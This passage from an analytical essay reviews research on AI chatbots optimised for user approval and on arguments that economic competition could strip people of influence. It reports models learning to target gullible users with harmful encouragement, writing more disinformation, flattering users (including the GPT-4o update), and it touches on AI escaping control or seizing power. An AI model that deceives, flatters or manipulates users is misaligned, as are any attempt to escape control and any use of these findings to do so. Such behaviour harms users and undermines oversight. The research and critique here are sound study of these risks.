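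In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and give it to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company could easily miss this, since a tester posing as an ordinary user would see nothing wrong. However, the experiment made these users easy to spot, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real users seldom reveal this so clearly, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations has more clues.

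The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer might wrongly think the problem was solved. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but in some settings it led to subtler manipulation.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025) gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, three writing tasks in *Moloch's Bargain*, an experiment whose name comes from Scott Alexander's essay on competitive traps. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

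For each item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different life stories, commented on both and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write more like the winner and discards the loser. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the simulated people's comments on both messages, so it can learn which parts they liked.

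Afterwards, the trained models competed against untrained ones for the simulated audience's votes, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table shows the results for text feedback. A trained model that had not improved would win 50 per cent of contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Problem | Messages with the problem before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
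| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models also used more populist language in the election task, up from 27 to 30 per cent of messages for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose from 1.6 to 1.9 per cent for Qwen and from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent for Llama. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post said 80. In another, a pitch for a watch case included a made-up claim that it contained silicone. This happened even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

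The paper's abstract makes the results sound more dramatic than they are. It reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales and a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. But the first figure means that Llama won 56.3 per cent of contests, not that it sold 6.3 per cent more, and the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent figure raised deception by 5.7 per cent. The most striking figure, a 189 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, does come from a single run, but it is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. Llama's disinformation fell in the same task.

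El and Zou checked one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). This supports using simulated audiences to predict which pitch will win, but it doesn't show that people were rewarding deception. If 2.6 per cent of those pitches misrepresented the product, about 24 did. Half of those would have won by chance, so even if all 24 won, they would account for only 12 of the roughly 57 wins above an even split. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, which a seller could presumably have achieved without the false claims.

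The results also depend on how the simulated people are described. When El and Zou described them by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, training still produced more populism and misrepresentation, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Simulated voters never find out that a claim was false, so real audiences might punish lies more, because they can look things up and remember who misled them.

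The experiment provides little evidence about competition between firms, since both messages in each training contest came from the same model. The work on simulated users shows that optimising for approval can cause deception as a side effect, but it does not measure how much deception this causes in a real market.

### The GPT-4o update

The best evidence from a real product comes from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

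OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others concerned the model's use of memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The same thing happens in the business plan example when approval is given more weight.

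The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small live trial liked it. That trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, since it measured much the same approval that the update had trained the model to win.

Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when its metrics looked good. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

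This is the only case here where a company's use of its customers' approval clearly seems to have made a popular product worse. It is weaker evidence about the profit motive, because OpenAI may have added the ratings expecting them to improve the answers. OpenAI's account, which it called an early assessment, also gives no figures for how many people were harmed. The quick reversal shows that a company can have good reasons to give up flattery, but this flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI noticed it over a weekend. If the model had become slightly more agreeable every month, the changes might have passed the same tests and remained in place.

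### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

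In the experiment closest to normal use, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the person's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the other, and their willingness to apologise or make amends was 0.49 points lower. In a similar experiment, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and a single AI response. The difference in how right they thought they were was about twice as large, and the difference in willingness to make amends was about three times as large.

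The flattering version was also more popular. In the live experiment, people rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They described it as objective or fair about as often as the other group described the critical version that way. Customers who mistake flattery for honest advice can't punish a company for it by switching to a competitor.

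But the live experiment had no neutral chatbot. The other version had instructions to treat people's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", so the experiment compared praise with condemnation. Some of the 1.04 points may come from people feeling guilty after the criticism, and some of the 13 per cent from people disliking being scolded. Cheng and colleagues also asked about people's intentions straight after the chat, and did not find out whether anyone later apologised. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people, and reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

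These experiments show that a company chasing return visits would have a reason to make its chatbot flatter people, and that flattery can make people less willing to repair a quarrel. They don't show that any company has made its chatbot flatter people for this reason. The researchers created the flattering chatbot themselves, and the sycophancy they found in commercial models could also come from attempts to be polite or from paid raters who like agreement.

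Loneliness and dependence take longer than a single chat to develop. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways. But participants chose how much to chat, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people chatted more. They also averaged only about 11 messages a day, so the trial is a poor guide to the effects of talking to a chatbot all evening for a year.

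### How common serious cases are

The largest study of real conversations comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without anybody reading them. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe something false, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment, meaning something that happens to one person in one situation, not humanity's permanent loss of influence.

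The most common severe problem was a risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that there were elaborate plots against them, or told them they were prophets. Claude rarely invented these beliefs itself; usually the user suggested something, Claude agreed, and the user built on the answer. In other conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users, who seem to have sent them unchanged.

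Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm as well as risk. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, users had done something that seemed to conflict with their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret a message never go back to tell the chatbot.

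If chatbots together had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates applied, about 76,000 a day would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. The number of people affected is harder to work out, because the cases must cluster among a small group who return to the same subject again and again. If each conversation instead carried an independent 0.048 per cent chance of a false belief, about a fifth of people who have ten conversations a week (520 a year) would adopt one every year, which is surely too high. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show how small the group is.

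The risk also varied by subject. Software development made up about 40 per cent of conversations, and fewer than 1 per cent of those carried even a moderate risk, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Other chatbots may have higher or lower rates, particularly those sold as companions.

Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. They gave fewer than average when they had acted against their own values, probably because they already regretted it. A company that trained a chatbot on these ratings alone would therefore reward some of the worst conversations.

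Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's own training encourages disempowering responses. They used a preference model, a program that scores responses for training by predicting which ones people would prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write up to 32 responses to each of 360 difficult prompts and chose the ones that the preference model scored highest. This did not much change how common disempowering responses were. The result counts against the idea that training on human preferences always makes chatbots more harmful, but it also shows that this preference model offered little protection.

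Among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Chatbots may have become worse, people may have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. The study shows that harm occurs and that users' ratings would be a bad guide to preventing it, but it doesn't show that competition caused the harm.

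None of this research measures the benefits as carefully as the harms. The great majority of conversations showed no serious problem, and many helped people with ordinary work. About one in 300 involved a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis. Some of these people had nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot that listened and sent them to a doctor may have done them a lot of good. Among users who relied on Claude to a moderate or severe degree, about a quarter had no working support from other people, and taking the chatbot away would not give them any.

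### Persuasion

A chatbot that can change people's minds would be valuable to advertisers and political campaigns. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of an online persuasion contest. The experts were less persuasive even when they chose the issue, researched it beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000.

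The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how fast it can supply information. After coaching, experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar results, in which facts mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual, though the research on tailoring conflicts. Changing your mind because of good information is not a harm, but false or one-sided claims are more worrying, since few people can check 20 of them in the middle of a conversation.

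Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well chatbots can persuade people. They did not study a company using that ability to sell things, and text conversations with paid participants may differ from arguments in ordinary life. Still, their result makes it matter more whether the company that runs a chatbot also takes money from people who want to persuade its users.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would show advertisements in ChatGPT. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presented them as a way to pay for wider access. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the first advertisements would go to logged-in American adults who used the free version or ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month. Pulse Nigeria's *OpenAI Confirms Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT as It Expands Cheaper Access* (2026) described paid subscriptions as free of advertising,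 but this isn't true of Go.

OpenAI promised to keep advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence what it says. It also promised never to sell conversations to advertisers and to let users turn off personalised advertising. According to AiNews, free users can also refuse all advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI would not optimise for the time users spend, or for revenue at the expense of their experience. The site also noted the pressure on OpenAI, which then had over $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments and reported annualised revenue of $20 billion.

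The business has grown quickly since. In March OpenAI said the trial had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and in May it announced plans to extend it to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It also began letting businesses buy advertisements through a self-service system, while keeping control over which advertisements appear. By September OpenAI was planning more formats and "more native ways" for businesses to deal with consumers inside ChatGPT. If a business can take part in the conversation, users may find it harder to tell the answer from the advertisement.

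The promise about time spent is the most relevant to engagement optimisation and will be the hardest for outsiders to check. A company could keep that promise and still tune the chatbot for more messages or more frequent visits, either of which would let the company show more advertisements. New York's new rules on engagement optimisation in chatbots protect only minors.

There is no good evidence yet that advertising has made ChatGPT worse for its users. The figures on user trust come from OpenAI itself, and trust is a poor measure of whether a chatbot serves its users well, because participants in Cheng's experiments trusted a chatbot more when it flattered them. A better test would send the same personal questions every month to accounts with and without advertisements, and compare how often the answers flatter the user or invite another message. If the answers grew steadily more flattering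 only in the accounts with advertisements, advertising would be the most likely cause.

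## How economic competition could remove people from control

Feeds and chatbots can harm people as users, but economic competition could also harm them as workers and citizens if companies and governments stop needing their labour. Some researchers think this could end in gradual disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses its influence. They make a good case that most people would lose bargaining power if machines could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, but a weaker one that those who own and direct the machines would lose power too.

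### The argument

The fullest statement of the argument is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the claim that large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, even if they are not always just. 80,000 Hours points out that these systems also produce wars and pollution, but over time the human population has grown, and people have become richer and lived longer.

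According to Kulveit and colleagues, systems such as the economy and government serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human labour and thought. If AI supplies the labour and thought, there will be less pressure on these systems to serve people. AI may also pursue a bad target more effectively than human staff, who get tired or have scruples. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a rich industry buys influence over a government. In the end people may be unable to regain their influence, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

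People could lose control this way even if every AI system did what its owner asked. That makes the argument closer to Critch's production web than to Christiano's story of AI with the wrong goals. The claim that the loss would be permanent is much stronger than the rest, since someone could accept everything else and still expect people to regain control.

### Why it helps to be needed

Suppose a government wants to close half its schools. Voters can vote it out, which is explicit control. But even a government that ignored voters would hesitate, because it needs literate workers who earn enough to pay taxes. That need gives people implicit control, which works without anybody exercising it. A dictator also depends on clerks to process his orders and soldiers willing to shoot.

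People's explicit control over institutions, through voting and spending, depends partly on the implicit control they have because institutions need their work. Consumers can influence companies only if they have money, and most people get theirs from wages. A government that cancelled an election today would risk running out of money because of strikes, and police might refuse its orders. If machines did most of the work and policing, cancelling an election would be much less risky.

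David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said that competition between nations, rather than moral progress, produced democracy, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and economies.

Pensioners are a difficult case for this view. They do little paid work, yet in rich democracies they receive a large part of public spending, partly because so many of them vote. Explicit control, such as voting, can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have the support of workers who expect to retire one day, and that support would be missing in a society where hardly anyone worked.

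### Why firms would replace people

Competition can push a company into a step it would rather avoid. If one haulage company replaces its planners with much cheaper software and cuts its prices, its rivals have to do the same or lose customers. The same pressure can also affect management decisions. 80,000 Hours imagines a company whose share price collapses when the board tries to overrule its AI adviser, because the AI had the better strategy.

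AI labour is also easy to copy. When demand for accountants rises, their pay rises too, because training more of them takes years. A company that has one good AI accountant can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the computers, so extra demand for accounting raises human accountants' pay much less.

Kulveit and colleagues add that the law treats workers and AI differently. Employers have to follow rules on pay, hours, safety and dismissal, few of which have an equivalent for software. American employers also pay a payroll tax of 7.65 per cent on most wages. An employer choosing between a worker earning $50,000 and an equally capable AI system costing $50,000 would pay $3,825 more for the worker in payroll tax alone.

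People may also stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them. A student who expects software to do most legal work in ten years has less reason to spend three years at law school, and a law firm that expects the same has less reason to train her. If enough people act on that forecast, firms will have too few experienced lawyers in ten years and will have to use the software, even if it is worse than they expected.

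### What happens when wages fall

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) at about 60 per cent, and consumer spending at about 70 per cent of GDP. In the simplified economy below, output starts at 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital (machines, buildings, shares) receive 40. Workers spend 90 per cent of their income and owners spend 40 per cent, so consumer spending totals 70. Labour's share then falls to 10 per cent in two scenarios, one in which output doubles and one in which it grows tenfold.

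| | Today | Output doubles | Output grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 180 | 900 |
| Workers' spending | 54 | 18 | 90 |
| Owners' spending | 16 | 72 | 360 |
| Consumer spending as a share of output | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| Workers' share of consumer spending | 77% | 20% | 20% |

If output doubles, workers lose two thirds of their income. This is absolute disempowerment, in which people have less than before and may eventually be unable to meet basic needs. If output grows tenfold, workers' wages rise by two thirds, but their share of consumer spending still falls from 77 to 20 per cent. This is relative disempowerment, and companies would have much less reason to make what workers wanted.

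Consumers as a whole would matter less too. Goods and services that consumers don't buy, such as data centres, power stations and government services, would make up 55 per cent of output instead of 30. Relative disempowerment could also become absolute. If demand from data centres tripled the price of electricity, a household whose income had risen by two thirds could afford less electricity than before.

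The example leaves out taxes, treats workers and owners as separate people, and assumes that owners keep spending 40 per cent of their income however rich they become. It also assumes the fall to 10 per cent.

### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues make similar arguments about culture and government. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that led its followers to starve usually died out with them. AI systems that write, perform and keep people company could spread ideas whether or not anyone who believes them survives. Those ideas might include the belief that people should hand over power to AI as quickly as possible.

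States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Individual income tax and payroll taxes supply about four fifths of American federal revenue, much of it from wages. A state that raised most of its money from a few AI companies would have good reason to favour those companies. It could also use AI to replace officials and soldiers who might object to its orders.

When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to defend it in others. Lower wages leave them with less money for newspapers, unions and campaigns. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their profits to lobby against taxes, or to fund media that present the change as progress. If the government then becomes less responsive to voters, it is less likely to redistribute those profits. But influence in one area could also help people regain it in another, since a government that still answers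 to voters can tax the companies and use the money to fund independent media. Kulveit and colleagues show how losses of influence could spread, but they don't show why the losses would spread faster than people could reverse them.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on what powerful people would want. Laine had argued earlier, in *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi*, that AI which replaces labour makes society care less about people and further entrenches existing powers. Drago named the problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of states that depend on oil or minerals to do less for ordinary citizens than states with more varied economies. A government funded by oil doesn't need a skilled population to pay taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies a similar source of income.

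*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that firms would first stop hiring for entry-level jobs and then lay people off at higher and higher levels, a process it calls "pyramid replacement". The people at the top could stay in charge, so the paper mainly describes power becoming concentrated, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think humanity as a whole could lose power.

Oil states support the analogy only in part. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in how they are ruled. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which also uses the analogy, wrongly claims that most citizens of the two countries live in abject poverty. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources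 Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian.

These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens' labour, at least if those institutions already exist. But the analogy may understate the danger from AI, because Saudi Arabia still needs people to run its ministries and guard its borders, and AI might do those jobs too.

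### Whether people could live on capital

The most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that its author describes as very rough. He accepts that wages could disappear, but points out that the income would go to the machines' human owners. If AI systems did somehow earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. He concludes that humans would keep economic power, but that it would be concentrated among a small number of people.

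How small that number is depends on who owns capital now. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest figure on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The poorer half have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which do not help build robots.

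Small savers may also be unable to buy the assets that rise most in value. Private firms, whose shares most people can't buy, now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Trammell thinks that after full automation almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the start, or their heirs, unless governments cooperated internationally to tax capital heavily.

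In either version of the example, taxing the owners' income at about 56 per cent and giving the money to workers would restore the workers' 60 per cent share of output. If output doubled, a tax of 22 per cent would replace the wages they had lost. The difficulty is political. Employers pay wages because they get work in return, and workers can stop working if they aren't paid. People who live on a government grant have no work to withhold, so they have to rely on votes and courts to keep the grant.

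Ownership also depends on the state. *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay critical of how economists treat advanced AI, notes that owning something often means that a company or government department keeps a database row with your name on it, and that somebody is willing to enforce it. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why humans would keep their property at all once machines could multiply without limit. The question is fair, but it needs an account of how the machines would get the property. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that competition would push people to let AI systems own anything, since an owner could tell the AI to make money and keep the proceeds.

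People's savings give them some influence too, because companies need money to build machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when automation would generate enough money to pay for its own growth without savings from wages. After that point, the economy could keep expanding even if workers had nothing left to invest.

### Whether people would still have work

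Most economists would question the assumption that human labour becomes unnecessary. Trammell explains that earlier machines did not have that effect because a worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so building more hammers makes each one less valuable and workers more valuable. He notes that capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. If AI did almost everything but some important goods still needed people, demand for their labour would rise sharply and labour's share of income could increase. He expects capital's share to approach 100 per cent only when labour is no longer a bottleneck. Workers might therefore be better off in an economy that automated 95 per cent of its tasks than they are in ours, provided enough of them could do the remaining 5 per cent.

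Economists also argue from comparative advantage that people might keep the jobs in which AI is least superior. A surgeon may type faster than her secretary but employ him anyway, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. The essay on post-AGI economics replies that a surgeon can't copy herself, whereas an AI company can start another copy of its software. A person could then charge no more than the copy costs. The essay suggests this might be a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, or less than a tenth of a cent an hour in the United States. Even at that wage, hiring a slower human wouldn't be worth the time it takes an employer to explain the job.

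The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a less alarming conclusion about pay. He studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, but wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does. If the computers needed to replace a nurse could earn $40 an hour in their best alternative use, a nurse can earn $40 an hour. He also allows that people might keep some work that isn't essential for growth. Pay could stay reasonable even as workers' share of the economy became tiny, as it does in the table when output grows tenfold. But wages would fall if computing power became very cheap.

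### Whether people would notice and act

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Drawing mainly on sociology, he argues that they include only feedback loops that make the danger worse and leave out those that would slow it down. People who expected to lose their jobs might form movements, elect different governments or refuse to use AI, and other people would organise against them. The effects could differ from country to country, and some trends might reverse. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

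The recent state laws on companion chatbots give this criticism some support. Lost jobs are at least as visible as the harms that prompted those laws, and people who lose their jobs can vote. But conflict won't necessarily help them, because a government frightened of unrest might buy more surveillance instead of sharing the profits.

People may find it harder to oppose losing influence when the same change makes them richer. In the tenfold economy, workers have two thirds more income and no obvious grievance, even though companies are much less attentive to them. A political movement would have to persuade them to give up some of that growth to keep influence that most of them rarely notice.

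Writers also disagree about when to act. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond with the help of better AI, so much of the work can wait. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* instead calls for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to become law before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Waiting makes sense only if people will still have enough power to act once the problem is obvious. Research can safely wait longer than basic protections such as voting rights or a tax system that doesn't depend on wages.

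### Whether AI would defend people's interests

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that humans were never in control and that Kulveit and colleagues give no real reason to think AI systems would collude against people. Any one person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society acting together, but society hardly ever acts together against one law-abiding person. According to the post, AI systems in China and America seem just as unlikely to cooperate, so checks and balances will probably last.

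People can lose out even if no one colludes against them. For example, a family can't find a flat if every landlord separately rents to someone richer. But having many AI systems with different owners would make it harder for a single group to seize everything, and would give people a better chance of finding a system that serves them.

AI could also warn people when they were about to lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies could lose their power if researchers had learned to align AI with its users' intentions. They would have truthful advisers far cleverer than themselves, and the leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. The paper's guess is that a world in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme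 concentration of power. The reasoning is sound for the people at the top, but it does much less to reassure everyone else.

AI's effect on who controls a government depends largely on whose instructions it follows. If a ministry's AI serves the institution, ministers may end up signing documents they don't understand. If it serves the president personally, he no longer needs officials who might refuse an illegal order. Rulers can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has no say in how much. That transition was not smooth, however. English kings noticed they were losing power, and some fought hard to keep it, including Charles I, who was executed.

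Ordinary people might choose bad AI advisers. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred a flattering chatbot and thought it was objective. The same essay that doubts total disempowerment describes how such preferences could bring it about. In its scenario, about 20 AI companies in several rival blocs sell assistants that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People who hand over more decisions get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. The cautious minority still has honest AI but owns a smaller share of the economy every year. The author found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, although it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of AI systems work on alignment.

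Handing decisions to an adviser can leave people better off, as long as they can dismiss the adviser if it starts to serve somebody else. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice gets more of what she wants, and a well-aligned AI could do the same for a government.

### What the labour market shows so far

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. These figures don't show how far employers have stopped depending on people, because a company that uses a chatbot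 to draft letters still needs its staff.

The clearest warning concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. We would expect this at the start of pyramid replacement, but the gap could also have other causes. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Many of the most exposed jobs are in software, and beginners often suffer first when hiring slows. An earlier version of the study found a gap even between workers at the same firms. This makes a general slump less likely to be the whole explanation, but doesn't rule out a fall in demand for particular occupations.

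People still appear to limit how much AI raises output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and find customers. If those tasks remain hard to automate, people who are good at them should become more valuable.

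None of these figures measures people's influence. A 23-year-old who can't find a programming job has been harmed, but she can still vote, and most employers still need workers. Evidence of disempowerment would look more like a long fall in labour's share of income, and governments that raised less of their money from taxes on wages and responded less to voters. Even then, researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from older causes such as lobbying and the decline of unions.

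The gap for young workers deserves the closest attention, because beginners who aren't hired can't become the experienced staff firms will need later. If hiring recovers as interest rates fall or as firms find new work for beginners, that part of the argument will look much weaker.

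## Whether slow harms can end in existential catastrophe

Some defenders of existential-risk research answer the complaint by arguing that slow harms matter to the field because they can lead to an existential catastrophe. This argument is fairly good as a claim that slow harms make people worse at stopping a sudden disaster, but much weaker as a prediction that harms will pile up until civilisation collapses and never recovers.

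Slow harm could end in existential catastrophe in three ways. Damage could accumulate until society collapses for good. People could permanently lose their influence over economies and governments, as in gradual disempowerment. Or a weakened society could fail to stop a sudden disaster that a healthier one would have stopped, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control.

Each way that slow harms could end in existential catastrophe depends on a further condition that may not hold. A collapse is existential only if nobody ever rebuilds, and a loss of human influence is existential only if people can never regain it. A weakened defence matters only if a sudden disaster occurs.

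Even Toby Ord, Kasirzadeh's main example of someone who pictures sudden events, allows for a gradual loss of influence. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage from his book about "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", though Ord finds it more plausible that an AI system would seize control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, add that a stable, repressive world regime built on surveillance would also meet Ord's definition.

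### From small failures to collapse

Kasirzadeh bases the accumulative account on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The account has four stages. The first is a perturbation, or initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads to connected systems, perhaps because other companies have built products on that model. Next it grows in a cascade, as each failure puts more strain on the parts that still work, or as one AI system uses another's faulty output and adds errors of its own. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

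A hypothetical power grid shows how slow damage and a sudden trigger work together. The grid has ten stations, each carrying a load of 90 with a limit of 100. If one fails, the other nine share its load, which adds 10 to each and brings them exactly to their limit, so the grid keeps running. But if demand creeps up over the years until each station carries 91, one failure leaves the others with just over 101 each, and they all fail. The extra load does no harm until a station fails. Investigators would probably blame that station, even though stations fail often and the grid used to keep running when one did.

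Kasirzadeh applies this to three large systems. In the economy, AI replaces routine office work and trades automatically, and most of its benefits go to people who already have the resources to use it. In politics, it helps propagandists manipulate opinion and governments watch their citizens. Citizens resist the surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. In the military, AI affects the balance of power between states and the research they fund. Trouble in any of these systems can spread to the others.

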